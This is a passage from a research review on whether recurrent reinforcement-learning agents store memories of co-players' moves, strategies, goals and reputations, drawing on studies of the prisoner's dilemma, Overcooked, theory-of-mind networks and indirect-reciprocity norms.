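| Partner's moves | Hidden state | Network's next move | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | (0.8, 0.5) | C | 1 |
| CC | (0.9, 0.6) | C | 1 |
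| DC | (0.9, −0.5) | C | 2 |
| D | (−0.8, 0.5) | D | 3 |
| CD | (−0.9, 0.6) | D | 3 |
| DD | (−0.9, −0.6) | D | 4 |

Clustering finds four groups. With some three-round games added to complete the rows, the transition table is:

| Group | Next move | If the partner cooperates | If the partner defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | go to 1 | go to 3 |
| 2 | C | go to 1 | go to 3 |
| 3 | D | go to 2 | go to 4 |
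| 4 | D | go to 2 | go to 4 |

Groups 1 and 2 have the same move and the same successors, so they merge. Groups 3 and 4 merge for the same reason. The two remaining states make up tit-for-tat. A probe could still read the partner's move in the round before last perfectly from the sign of the second memory unit, but minimisation discards that information because the agent's moves don't depend on it.

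The result depends heavily on which games the researcher records. If the network plays only against a copy of itself, both cooperate forever and the histories are C, CC, CCC and so on. The extracted machine has one state, always cooperates, and matches the network's move in every recorded round. Networks that play grim or win-stay lose-shift would give the same machine. Koul and colleagues made their Atari recordings more varied by letting the network play for a random number of steps and then replacing some of its actions with random ones. Here the researcher has to alter the partner's moves instead, because the self-play games don't include the network's response to a defection.

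A partner that rarely defects is nearly as bad as one that never does. If the partner defects once in 1,000 rounds, a machine that always cooperates agrees with the tit-for-tat network in 99.9% of rounds but is wrong in every round that follows a defection. The researcher should report agreement separately for those rounds. Koul and colleagues ran into this problem in the game Breakout, where the player must press a button to continue after clearing the first board. Their machines never learned to press it and scored at most 423, compared with 773 for the original network.

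Random errors supply the missing defections but can make the transition table wrong. Suppose the network plays win-stay lose-shift, so its next move depends partly on the move it actually made, and one in twenty of its moves flips by accident. If a researcher treats only the partner's moves as input, the same state and input will lead to one successor state 95% of the time and another 5% of the time. If the researcher keeps only the more frequent successor, an accident will put the machine and the network in opposite states until the next accident, and in long games they will agree only about half the time. Recording both players' moves as input gives each combination of state and input a single successor.

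### Machines evolved for the prisoner's dilemma

No one appears to have published a finite-state machine extracted from a recurrent policy trained on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, though the search for such work was limited. The nearest evidence comes from strategies that were finite-state machines from the start. In *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017) evolved such machines to score well against a large library of known strategies. Their algorithm normally ran for 500 generations, each time keeping the best 10 of 40 candidates and varying them to produce the rest.

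One design had 16 states, and training left two of them unused, so the number of available states is only an upper limit on the memory a strategy uses. Harper and colleagues also acknowledge that smaller machines may be enough. Their machines choose a move from the current state and the partner's last move, so tit-for-tat needs only one state in this format. A 16-state machine could need up to 32 states in the format used for the extracted machines above, where the state alone determines the move.

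Harper and colleagues trained one 16-state machine in games without errors and another in games where each move had a 5% chance of flipping. They then entered both in tournaments of 176 strategies, with the same payoffs as the table game above.

| Machine | Points per round, no noise | Median rank | Points per round, 5% noise | Median rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 states, trained without noise | 2.952 | 2 | 2.375 | 10 |
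| 16 states, trained with noise | 2.919 | 6 | 2.515 | 3 |
| 4 states, trained without noise | 2.910 | 8 | 2.393 | 7 |

Training with noise lowered the machine's score by 0.03 points per round in error-free games and raised it by 0.14 in noisy ones. Without noisy training, the 16-state machine did slightly worse in the noisy tournament than the four-state machine. This is probably because accidental defections lead to histories that seldom occur in error-free training, so selection had little effect on the transitions that follow them.

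The top scorers in the error-free tournament never defected first. Any two of them would always cooperate with each other, so state machines extracted from records of those games could not be used to distinguish their strategies.

### When reward teaches the state

Extraction starts with a network that is already trained. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) studies the separate question of whether reward leads a network to form the right states, using machines whose true state the experimenter always knows. Its tasks have only one agent, so they bear on social dilemmas only indirectly.

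In each episode, a hidden machine reads a sequence of symbols and changes state after each one. At every step, the agent chooses the symbol with probability p (one half in the main experiments), and otherwise the environment picks one at random. The agent sees every symbol but never the state. It gets a reward of 1 if the machine ends in an accepting state and 0 otherwise. In the parity task, the sequence must contain an even number of 1s for the agent to earn the reward. Similarly, a player using win-stay lose-shift has to track whether its partner has defected an even or odd number of times.

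Allchin computes the best possible result exactly. Let V(q, r) be the chance of success from state q with r steps left, and let δ(q, a) be the state that follows q after symbol a. At the end, V(q, 0) is 1 in an accepting state and 0 in any other. Before that,

V(q, r) = p · maxₐ V(δ(q, a), r − 1) + (1 − p) · meanₐ V(δ(q, a), r − 1)

In the parity task, an agent that knows the state always succeeds if it controls the last symbol and succeeds half the time if it doesn't. The best possible success rate is therefore 75%. Random play succeeds 50% of the time, which is 0.67 of the best possible rate, so an agent that scores 0.67 has learned nothing useful.

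A linear probe then measures how well the true state can be read from the network. The network's "recovery" is (acc − m)/(1 − m), where acc is the probe's accuracy and m is the accuracy of always guessing the most common state. Recovery is 0 if the probe does no better than that guess and 1 if it is always right. Allchin also trained the same type of recurrent network directly on the true states, and it learned to predict them perfectly, even in sequences four times longer than those in training. So when a reward-trained network falls short, the cause is its training rather than its capacity.

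The table below compares training methods on parity and on a task that requires finding the remainder when a binary number is divided by three. Reward is a fraction of the best possible reward, and the probe gap is acc − m. A2C is a plain actor-critic method, and PPO is a stronger one.

| Training | Parity: reward | Parity: probe gap | Remainder by 3: reward | Remainder by 3: probe gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
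| Random play | 0.67 | – | 0.48 | – |
| A2C | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| A2C, five times longer | 0.67 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.34 |
| PPO | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.96 | 0.34 |

Longer training with A2C solved the remainder task but did not improve results on parity. PPO made progress on both, but its parity results varied widely between runs. It fell behind again on harder versions of the remainder task. With division by 11, its probe gap was less than a third of that of a network also trained to predict the true state.

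Allchin attributes much of the difficulty to whether the machine is a permutation automaton, which researchers can check before training. In a permutation automaton, such as one that computes parity, no symbol sends two different states to the same next state, so later symbols never erase the effect of earlier ones. Allchin trained networks with PPO on 153 randomly generated machines and counted average recovery below 0.5 as a failure. Networks failed on 86 of the 103 permutation automata and 20 of the 50 others. Allchin deliberately included many permutation automata, which are otherwise uncommon, so the overall failure rate applies only to this sample.

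The proposed explanation is that early actions receive a weak learning signal. In the parity task, a single random symbol later in the episode makes even and odd equally likely, so the final reward carries no information about what the agent did before that symbol. Allchin proves an upper limit on the learning signal for an early action when the agent does not yet respond to what it sees. When p is one half, that limit halves with each step after the action. The limit may not hold once the agent begins to respond to the symbols, so the proof does not show that parity is unlearnable.

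Among the reciprocal strategies, win-stay lose-shift has the permutation structure. Tit-for-tat and grim do not, because an opponent's defection puts them in the "defect" state whichever state they were in. If Allchin's result also held in the prisoner's dilemma, agents would learn the memory for tit-for-tat or grim from reward more easily than the memory for win-stay lose-shift. But this difference might disappear, because the prisoner's dilemma gives a reward every round and an agent that sees its own last move can play win-stay lose-shift without counting anything.

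Networks rarely earned high reward without recovering the state. Of the 106 machines on which they failed to recover it, only two had rewards of at least 0.85 of the best possible. Low reward was much harder to interpret, because it occurred both with and without the state. On a task that required a sequence to end in 1000, the network earned only 0.41 although the probe gap was 0.62, so it carried the state but chose badly. On a task based on the check digit of product barcodes, reward was also far below the best possible, but the probe was near chance, so the network had not learned the state.

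Two of Allchin's repairs use information that only the experimenter has. One adds a reward at each step for moving to a state with a higher V, and the other trains the network to predict the true state. Both brought the probe gap to about 0.3 on parity and 0.35 on the remainder task. In seven networks trained with the second repair, Allchin also moved hidden states along the probe's direction. This changed the action as predicted in 32–68% of cases, compared with 0–21% for random changes of the same size.

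The other repairs change the task. Allchin tested them on the remainder after division by five, using three to five training runs per version.

| Version of the task | Reward | Probe gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| With an added symbol that leaves the state unchanged | 0.89 | 0.27 |
| With an extra signal that reveals the state on 10% of steps | 0.90 | 0.38 |
| With the same signal, and training to predict it | 0.93 | 0.47 |

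The size of these improvements is uncertain, because a separate set of five runs on the original task had an average reward of 0.72. Still, the extra signal helped even though it was informative on only 10% of steps and pure noise on the rest. Training the network to predict the signal helped most on sequences longer than any seen in training, where it raised reward from 0.61 to 0.80.

A co-player's visible behavior could be such a signal. In the table game, a tit-for-tat partner's next move reveals its state every round. An agent in the Clean Up orchard may go a long time without seeing who is at the river. Allchin's results suggest that even occasional glimpses could make it much easier for the agent to learn from reward to keep track of who is there.

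## Predicting what others will do and representing who they are

An agent that keeps track of a co-player may be storing any of four things about it:

- its *next action*, a forecast of what it is about to do;
- its *past actions*, a record of what it has done so far;
- its *type*, a stable property such as its strategy, skill or reward function;
- its *goal*, the outcome it is working towards at the moment.

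A co-player's type, goals, actions and record usually vary together, because its type shapes its goals, its goals lead to actions, and its actions make up its record. To separate two of them, a researcher needs situations in which one varies without the other.

| Pair | A case where they come apart |
|---|---|
| Next action and past actions | A Clean Up bot on a fixed schedule has cleaned for 200 steps and is about to start eating |
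| Next action and type | After a round of mutual cooperation, a tit-for-tat partner and one that always cooperates will both cooperate again |
| Next action and goal | Two co-players step towards the agent, one to reach the apples behind it and the other to zap it |
| Past actions and type | After the first round, a tit-for-tat player that meets a constant defector builds up the same record as a constant defector |
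| Past actions and goal | Two agents have taken the same path to a junction, one heading for a blue object and the other for a pink one |
| Type and goal | A cook who is slow at serving remains slow at it while fetching onions |

In a social dilemma, it matters whether an agent represents its partner's type or only predicts the partner's next action. An agent whose memory holds only the prediction that its partner will cooperate next cannot tell whether the partner would punish a defection. That depends on the partner's strategy, which their actions do not reveal as long as both cooperate.

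### Networks trained to model others

*Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) introduced the ToMnet, the best-known early attempt to have a network learn about other agents. Psychologists use "theory of mind" to mean attributing desires, beliefs and intentions to others. The ToMnet observes the full layout of a grid world and an agent's moves in it, and learns to predict what the agent will do, but it never acts or earns reward itself.

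It has three parts:

1. The character net turns each of the agent's past episodes into a vector and adds the vectors up: e_char = Σⱼ f(episode j).
2. The mental-state net reads the current episode so far, together with that sum: e_mental = g(current episode, e_char).
3. The prediction net takes both vectors and the current state. It outputs probabilities for the agent's next action, for the object it will end up consuming, and for where it will spend its time.

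The names reflect what the designers hoped each part would do. Training only requires the predictions to be accurate.

In the simplest experiment, each agent picks among five moves with fixed probabilities and ignores its surroundings. The best possible forecast then depends on how often the agent has made each move. If it has made move a on nₐ of N occasions, the probability that it makes the move again is

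(nₐ + α)/(N + 5α)

where α describes the population the agent comes from. A small α means that most agents in the population strongly favour one move. After a single step to the left, the forecast for another is 96% if α is 0.01 and only 25% if α is 3. The ToMnet came close to this ideal, and its character vectors sorted agents by their move counts. Within one population, the record, the type estimate and the forecast are all functions of the same counts here, so finding one of them gives no reason to prefer it over the others.

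Rabinowitz and colleagues next studied agents with different goals, giving each agent its own fixed rewards for four objects in a maze. When they limited the character vector to two numbers, agents with the same favourite object clustered together, even when the ToMnet had been trained only to predict the next move.

That result depended on the size of the vector. In a harder task, where the vector had eight numbers, Rabinowitz and colleagues could find little structure until they added a penalty on the amount of information in it. Two of the numbers then encoded which of three kinds of agent the ToMnet was observing, and two others encoded that agent's favourite object. One kind of agent could not see the maze, and its moves did not reveal which object it preferred. The vector still identified these agents' kind, but because it had no evidence of their preference, the numbers for the favourite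 object stayed at their default values. The same limit applies to a co-player's reward function in a social dilemma. If a preference does not affect anything the agent can observe, the agent's memory cannot encode it, and a probe that finds it there indicates a flaw in the experiment.

The ToMnet is most famous for a version of the Sally–Anne test, in which children watch a character put an object somewhere and leave, see someone else move it, and then say where the character will look for it. In the grid version, an agent sees its favourite object but has to step on a star first, and when it does, the objects sometimes swap places. The agent can see only two squares in each direction. It was much less likely to turn back to the old spot if the swap happened in view, but after a swap out of view it turned back as it did without a swap. The ToMnet received every swap as input and still predicted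 both patterns, although it overestimated the effect of distant swaps.

The ToMnet's predictions followed the same pattern when its training data contained no swaps. Rabinowitz and colleagues found this the most surprising result, but it also suggests a simpler explanation. A network could make these predictions by learning that anything far from an agent has little effect on its next step, without representing the agent's beliefs. In a further experiment, they trained the agents to report their estimate of each object's location through a side output that had no influence on their moves, and trained the ToMnet to predict these reports.

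Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht, in *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, put a model of others inside an agent that acts and has only a partial view. An encoder reads the agent's own observations and actions and produces an embedding zₜ, a short vector meant to summarise the other agent. During training, a decoder has to reconstruct from zₜ what the other agent is seeing and doing at that moment. The loss over an episode of H steps is

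L = (1/H) Σₜ [(ôₜ − oₜ)² − log p̂(aₜ)]

Here oₜ is the other agent's observation, ôₜ is its reconstruction, and p̂(aₜ) is the probability the decoder assigned to the other agent's actual action. The policy receives zₜ as an extra input, but the reward signal does not change the encoder.

They tested the agent in three games, one cooperative, one competitive and one mixed, against ten fixed policies in each. For comparison, they trained a recurrent agent on reward alone and another agent with a classifier that learned which of the ten policies it was facing. In all three games, the agent with the reconstruction loss earned returns closer to those of an agent that could see all of the others' observations and actions than to those of the reward-only agent. The agent with the classifier did nearly as well in the cooperative game, where the policies differed sharply. In the other two games, it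 could not tell the policies apart and earned lower returns than the agent with the reconstruction loss.

In the cooperative game, the decoder recovered the other agent's action more than 90% of the time after ten steps. This is expected because the network was trained on the right answers, so it is little evidence of what an agent would learn from reward. The reward-only agent earned lower returns, which suggests that its memory held less useful information about the others, but the returns aren't enough to identify which of the four contents was missing.

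### An embedding that did not tell partners apart

Papoudakis and Albrecht got the opposite outcome in a small prisoner's dilemma example, using an earlier design described in *Variational Autoencoders for Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Systems* (2020). Their agent played 25 rounds against a partner that either always defected or played tit-for-tat, and had to work out which. Their plots showed separate clusters of embeddings for the two partners.

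In *Knowing one's opponents*, a bachelor's project at Delft, van der Toorn and Yorke-Smith tried to replicate this. They say their encoder learned only from the ordinary actor-critic loss, with no reconstruction target. It placed the embeddings for a defector, a tit-for-tat player and an unconditional cooperator in the same region. The same agent without the embedding earned slightly more on average, though its results varied more between runs. In a tournament, their best model still cooperated reliably and retaliated when others defected.

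They caution that they had little time for tuning and that some settings failed to learn at all. But the task may also explain the result. At every step the agent observes both players' previous moves, so it can play tit-for-tat without memory. With payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1, tit-for-tat scores −1 against the defector and 50 against the other tit-for-tat player, for an average of 24.5, which van der Toorn and Yorke-Smith give as the optimum. An agent could therefore get the full score without representing its partner's type, so an embedding of that type could add almost nothing. The unconditional cooperator is the partner whose type would have been useful to know, because an agent can exploit it without consequences. The agent had not met this partner in training and cooperated with it.

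### Partner skill in agents trained only on reward

*Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies et al., 2025) provides the most direct evidence that reward alone can produce a representation of a partner. The agents play Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a small kitchen and earn a common reward for each soup they deliver. Because the game is fully cooperative, the agents have nothing to reciprocate or punish, so the results bear on social dilemmas only indirectly.

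The learning agent had a recurrent layer of 128 units and no extra objective for modelling its partner, though it received temporary rewards for useful kitchen steps early in training. The partner could do two jobs, putting ingredients in the pot and serving soup. It had a waiting time between actions for each job, so one partner might be quick with ingredients and slow at serving. Training partners had waiting times of 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 or 9 steps, drawn separately for each job, and test partners had 0, 2, 3, 8 or 10. Unusually, one of the agent's actions set which job the partner was working on.

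In the terms used above, the partner's speeds are its type and its current job is its goal. The agent doesn't need to infer the job, because it assigns it, but it does need to infer the speeds to assign jobs well.

Recurrent agents trained with many partners delivered more soup with new partners than recurrent agents trained with one partner or agents without memory. They were also better at giving each partner the job it did faster. In a second experiment, Mon-Williams and colleagues replaced the partner halfway through a 600-step episode with one that had the opposite strengths. After the change, soup production rose again, and the agent moved the new partner from mostly doing the first job to mostly doing the second. In a two-dimensional plot, the agent's hidden states shifted towards the region typical of the new kind of partner.

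They recorded the agents' hidden states with 46 partners in five kitchen layouts, using 20 random seeds for each combination. They trained linear probes to classify the partner's speed at each job from the average hidden state up to a given step. The probes did no better than chance at the start of an episode. Their accuracy then rose in all three training conditions, but to different levels.

| Training condition | Partners varied? | Agent assigns the partner's job? | Decodability of partner's speed |
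|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Yes | Yes | Highest |
| Single partner | No | Yes | Middle |
| No influence | Yes | No | Lowest |

Agents that met many partners but could not direct them carried less information about their partners' speed than agents trained with only one partner. Mon-Williams and colleagues conclude that agents model their partners when they can act on what they learn, and that variety in partners is not enough.

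The single-partner agents also give a reason for caution, because probes could read the partner's speed from them even though it never changed in their training and they had no reason to learn to infer it. A fast partner fills pots sooner and gets more soup out, which changes what the agent observes. Any network that passes its observations on to its hidden state will show these effects, especially in an average over hundreds of steps. Ruling out this explanation would require a baseline from the observations or from an untrained network, but the comparison probe received only random numbers.

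The gap between the full and no-influence conditions is better evidence, but it has other possible explanations. Agents in the full condition tend to assign each partner the job it does faster, so a probe could partly predict speed from the agent's own instructions. In the no-influence condition, the experimenters switched the partner's job, apparently halfway through the episode. Until then, the agent had seen the partner do only one job and had no information about its speed at the other.

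The design limits the conclusions in two more ways. Mon-Williams and colleagues split the data by random seed, using 16 seeds to train the probes and 4 to test them, so the training and test data came from the same partners. The accuracy therefore doesn't show that the same direction in the hidden state would reveal a new partner's speed. The researchers also trained five agents per layout and kept the one with the highest return, and they chose the agent's speed because a faster agent learned to ignore its partner and a slower one struggled to learn a good policy.

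A third experiment removed the agent's view of the kitchen, so it could observe only its own position, its orientation and whatever it was holding. The partners now handled only ingredients and differed in how often they acted at random. With six new partners, blind recurrent agents trained with varied partners delivered an average of 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for those trained with a single partner and 1.08 for blind agents without memory. Mon-Williams and colleagues write that the blind agents developed internal representations of their partners, but they report only soup deliveries for these agents, with no probe results. The scores show that memory and varied training helped, but not what information the memory held.

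Neither the main text nor the appendix reports any intervention on a hidden state. Partner speed may well be decodable, but it remains open whether these agents causally use it. As a possible future test, Mon-Williams and colleagues suggest starting an agent with the final hidden state from an earlier episode and seeing whether it adapts faster to the same partner.

### When memory of a partner pays

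If agents can do well without memory, nothing pushes them to store facts about their partners. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, checked how often this is the case in 37 scenarios from popular cooperative benchmarks, including Overcooked. They trained recurrent and memoryless agents in matched pairs and tested whether the recurrent ones earned more. They also measured

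I(Hₜ; Aₜ | Oₜ)

which is how much the hidden state Hₜ reveals about the agent's action Aₜ beyond what the current observation Oₜ already reveals. It is zero if the action depends on the present observation alone.

All the trained policies depended somewhat on history, but memory was needed for high returns in only 43% of the scenarios. An agent's actions can therefore reflect its past even where a memoryless agent would do just as well. Memory can also help when actions depend only weakly on history. In one communication task, it raised the return by a statistically significant 6.5 points, although history accounted for only about 6% of the uncertainty in actions that remained after the current observation. Before probing for a partner model, researchers should check that a memoryless agent does worse. Mon-Williams and colleagues made this check and found that their memoryless agents did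 worse.

Even when memory would help an agent earn more reward, training may not find a strategy that uses it. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, argue that an agent trained on reward with many partners can settle into one fixed way of playing that works tolerably with all of them. They illustrate this with a 16-round signalling game. One player sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four signals, and the other either guesses the number or passes. A correct guess earns 1 point, a wrong guess loses 1, and a pass scores 0. Each trained pair develops its own code, so a newcomer has to infer its partner's code from earlier rounds.

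With few training partners, a single reward-trained agent did about as well as a system built to infer the partner's intentions and choose among specialist policies, but it did worse than that system as the number of partners grew. Ni and colleagues report the same trend in Overcooked, where they train their inference module on labelled intentions such as picking up an onion. They compare scores and don't probe the single agent's hidden states, so the claim that it stopped adapting is based on its behaviour.

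### Varied partners in the prisoner's dilemma

Varied partners had a more striking effect in an actual social dilemma. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained recurrent agents on a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against simple partners that used memory-one strategies with randomly drawn probabilities. The agents were not told which kind of partner they were facing.

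The agents learned to cooperate with each other, but they ended up in mutual defection when Weis and colleagues either removed the simple partners or told each agent at the start who its partner was. Weis and colleagues separately tested each of the three steps in the proposed explanation.

1. They trained an agent only against the simple partners. It learned to work out during a game how a given partner plays, and to move towards the best response. This learning happens entirely in its hidden state, which is what "in-context" means here.
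2. They froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The newcomer learned extortion: it made cooperation the other's best response while keeping the larger share of the payoff for itself.
3. They trained two extortionists against each other. Each one's pressure pushed the other towards cooperation, first within games and then, through training, across them.

The third step was less reliable for agents that used a plain actor-critic method. They moved towards cooperation at first, but some later fell back into mutual defection, depending on the random seed.

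All this evidence is behavioural, but it does show that an agent that adapts to each of the simple partners must carry some information from earlier rounds in its hidden state. The partners' best responses differ, and the previous round alone doesn't reveal which partner the agent is facing. The experiments don't establish whether the agent keeps a record of the partner's moves, an estimate of its strategy or a forecast of its behaviour. A running total of the agent's own payoffs could also supply part of this information.

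Weis and colleagues take the test in which agents were given their partner's identity as evidence that cooperation depends on inference during the game, but another explanation is possible. The label also let each agent distinguish other learners from simple partners, so it could learn a separate way of playing against each. Games between learners would then be much like training without the simple partners, and agents would defect in both cases for the same reason.

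Probing these agents would be a natural next step. The actor-critic agents are the better candidates because the other method explicitly trains its network to predict the next observation, which includes the partner's move, so a forecast of that move can be read from the network by design.

A probe would still have to separate a record from an estimate of strategy. For a simple partner, the best estimate comes directly from the record. If the partner has cooperated k times in the n rounds that followed a given result, the best estimate of its probability of cooperating after that result is

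(k + 1)/(n + 2)

because all probabilities were equally likely at the start. Total cooperation is not enough to calculate this. If an agent alternates between cooperating and defecting, a tit-for-tat partner and one that flips a coin will both cooperate in about half the rounds, but only the tit-for-tat partner's moves depend on the agent's. The length of the record separates the two contents further. A partner that has cooperated 4 times out of 5 has an estimated probability of 0.71, and one that has cooperated 40 times out of 50 has 0.79. A hidden state that stores the estimate should look similar in the two cases, while one that stores the count should look very different.

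## Reputation held in memory

The records discussed so far concern how a co-player has treated the agent itself. An agent can also respond to how a co-player has treated third parties, which is called indirect reciprocity. Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of indirect reciprocity by image scoring*, argued that such reciprocity can favour cooperation even if the same two individuals never meet again.

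Theorists usually study reputation in the donation game. A donor decides whether to pay a cost c so that a recipient gains a larger benefit b. Helping always leaves the donor worse off in that encounter, so a selfish donor has a reason to help only if its choice affects how others treat it later.

### Three ways to judge a refusal

An image score rises when a player helps and falls when it refuses, whoever the recipient was. Milinski, Semmann and colleagues (2001) explain in *Cooperation through indirect reciprocity* that the strategy that evolved in the early models was to help everyone with, for example, a positive score. Many later models allow the score only two values, good after helping and bad after refusing. The score then records only the player's last move as a donor, so a probe that detects it has detected a memory of one observed move.

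Under image scoring, a donor who refuses to help a known defector loses as much reputation as one who refuses to help a cooperator, so players damage their own standing by being selective about whom they help. According to *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity*, errors and unconditional defectors can both undermine the rule.

Standing rules avoid this by considering the recipient's reputation. Two of them, simple standing and stern judging, are among the "leading eight" norms that Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa found could sustain cooperation. The table gives the donor's new reputation under each rule. The definition of image scoring comes from *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* (Anastassacos, García and colleagues, 2021), and the others come from *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity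 under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025).

| What the donor does | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps a good recipient | Good | Good | Good |
| Refuses a good recipient | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Helps a bad recipient | Good | Good | Bad |
| Refuses a bad recipient | **Bad** | **Good** | **Good** |

Image scoring and simple standing differ only in the last row. Stern judging also assigns a bad reputation to donors who help a bad recipient, so it gives the opposite result from image scoring whenever the recipient is bad. Some of the leading eight norms also depend on the donor's earlier reputation. Under the norm called standing, for example, refusing a bad recipient leaves the donor's reputation unchanged.

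### Telling image score from standing

All three rules in the table require an observer to store one good-or-bad value per co-player, but they differ in how that value is updated. Under image scoring, the observer can update the donor's value from the donor's act alone, while under a standing rule it also needs the current value it has stored for the recipient.

Finding a good-or-bad value for each player in an agent's memory therefore doesn't show which rule the agent uses. The researcher has to look at refusals of bad recipients, which may be rare. Suppose an agent watches 1,000 encounters, and donors refuse a bad recipient in 50 of them. Image scoring and simple standing agree on the other 950, so a probe for standing would be right 95% of the time even if the agent's memory held only image scores.

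A better test compares two histories that end with the same refusal:

- B refuses to help a player in good standing. A then refuses to help B.
- B helps a player in good standing. A then refuses to help B.

A's two-valued image score is bad in both histories. Under either standing rule, A is good after the first history and bad after the second. But B's reputation also differs between the histories, and a probe might be detecting that difference instead. The researcher can remove it by having B help a player in good standing at the end of both histories, which makes B good under all three rules. If the agent then meets A and cooperates more after the first history, image scoring cannot explain its behaviour.

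Stern judging is also useful because it gives a donor a good reputation exactly when the donor's act matches the recipient's reputation. As with win-stay lose-shift, a linear probe cannot detect this match from the two values alone, so a probe that gets all four cases right is reading more than a copy of the inputs. The researcher still needs an untrained network as a baseline, because random connections can also mix the two inputs in a way that lets a linear probe detect the match.

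The labels for such a probe should come from what the agent saw. Kawakatsu, Michel-Mata and colleagues (2024), in *When do stereotypes undermine indirect reciprocity?*, distinguish public reputations, which everyone agrees on, from private ones, which can differ between observers. In Clean Up, a probe trained on labels from the simulator's full log could fail on an agent that accurately tracks others' reputations from its own partial view.

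### Agents that receive a reputation label

Many reinforcement learning studies give the agent its co-player's reputation as an input, so the agent doesn't have to track it. Decoding that label from the hidden state then shows little, because a network can pass an input along without using it. The result would be more informative if the label could still be decoded after the experimenter stopped supplying it, or if the decoded label changed correctly after the agent saw a new act and before the next label arrived.

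Anastassacos and colleagues tested whether learners use such a label. Ten agents met in random pairs and played a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating lowered an agent's own payoff by 1 and raised its partner's by b. A central authority labelled everyone by stern judging, with an error rate of one in 1,000. Each agent saw its partner's label and learned by Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated value of each action in each situation. The agents had no recurrent memory to probe.

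The agents mostly learned to defect and ignore the labels. With b at 5, stern judging produced hardly more cooperation than a norm under which everyone is labelled bad, although evolutionary models predict 70–75% cooperation. Even with b at 10, cooperation reached only about 40%. Everyone defecting is still an equilibrium under a good norm, because an agent gains nothing from a good label if nobody responds to it.

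The labels also have no meaning until the agents give them one. A population can cooperate by helping those labelled 1 and refusing those labelled 0, or by doing the reverse. When Anastassacos and colleagues added an "introspective" reward, based on how well an agent's policy would do against itself, they found both conventions, sometimes within one population. That split limited cooperation to at most 75%. Fixing two of the ten agents to help only those labelled good solved the problem by showing the others which label to reward. If researchers probed networks trained in this way, they could find the label without learning whether it led the agent to help or to refuse.

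In a harder version, the agents also had to learn how to assign the labels, and a randomly chosen third party judged each encounter. They reached 80% cooperation only when half the population was fixed and the rest received the introspective reward. They settled on image scoring three-quarters of the time, even though they could have learned stern judging. This suggests that a trained network won't necessarily represent reputation by the rule theorists consider most stable.

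Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, work out when learners have enough reason to protect their reputation. Their agents see a partner's two-valued label with probability q and otherwise treat the partner as good. Under image scoring, helping good partners and refusing bad ones is stable if

γqb > c

where γ is how much the agent values the next round relative to the present one. Helping costs c now. Refusing gives the agent a bad label, which costs it b in the next round if its next partner sees the label. When b is five times c and γ is 0.9, seeing the label in a little over 22% of encounters is enough. In the simulations of this case, the agents refused bad partners by design and learned only whether to help good ones.

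If the labels are almost always visible, the corresponding condition for the leading eight is γb > c. The agents of Anastassacos and colleagues appear to have met it easily, with γ at 0.99 and b at 5, but still defected. Learners may therefore fail to find a stable reputation strategy even when one exists. In simulations by Geng and colleagues, agents that started as defectors did reach all eight cooperative strategies, and the same work shows that noise from small samples of experience can help learners escape defection.

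*The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) gives the donor a richer input, the signals that past recipients have sent about the current recipient. Each signal is a number between 0 and 1 with no fixed meaning. The learner also sends signals about those who donate to it. For each opponent, it fits a separate model of how that opponent acts and signals, using only its own past interactions with them. It then uses these models to calculate how changing its own behaviour would affect its reputation and, later, its reward.

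Against one conditional cooperator and one constant defector, this learner earned 99% of what full cooperation would yield. Standard methods learned policies that hardly varied with the recipient's reputation, and two of these methods produced policies that gave almost nothing to anyone. The networks trained with standard methods received reputation information throughout, so a probe of their early layers might well find it, even though it had almost no effect on their actions. The successful learner used separate networks to model others during training, so its results don't show that its policy stores a model of anyone.

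In *Emergence of cooperation* (2026), reputation instead controls how much weight agents give to different sources of information while they learn, so it can change how they eventually behave without being stored in their memory during play.

### Contribution records in Clean Up

In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021) added reputation to Clean Up, a sequential social dilemma. They trained 120 recurrent agents per condition to play in groups of five and compared them with 120 human participants. In the identifiable condition, players could tell each other apart and everyone's contributions were common knowledge. In the anonymous condition, players were largely indistinguishable.

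The agents received a smoothed record of their own and their peers' recent contributions as an input, alongside the image of their surroundings. They also received an extra reward for keeping up with the group:

rᵢ = −α max(c̄ − c_self, 0) − β max(c_self − c̄, 0)

Here c_self is how much pollution the agent has cleaned and c̄ is the group average. McKee and colleagues drew α from 2.4 to 3.0 and β from 0.16 to 0.20, so the penalty for falling below the average was about 15 times the penalty for exceeding it by the same amount.

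When they were identifiable, both agents and humans cleaned more, collected more apples, took turns at the river more often, and divided it into territories less often. Turn-taking is the interesting result because the extra reward has no term for it.

However, the record of contributions and the motive to care about it were built in. A probe for the group's average contribution would probably succeed, because the agent can calculate that average from its input and training penalises deviations from it. The formula concerns the agent's own reputation and has no term for withholding help from a particular low contributor, which would be difficult in Clean Up anyway. The match with human behaviour supports the model as a description of what groups do, but the human players may have kept track of something quite different.

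### Agents that have to build a reputation

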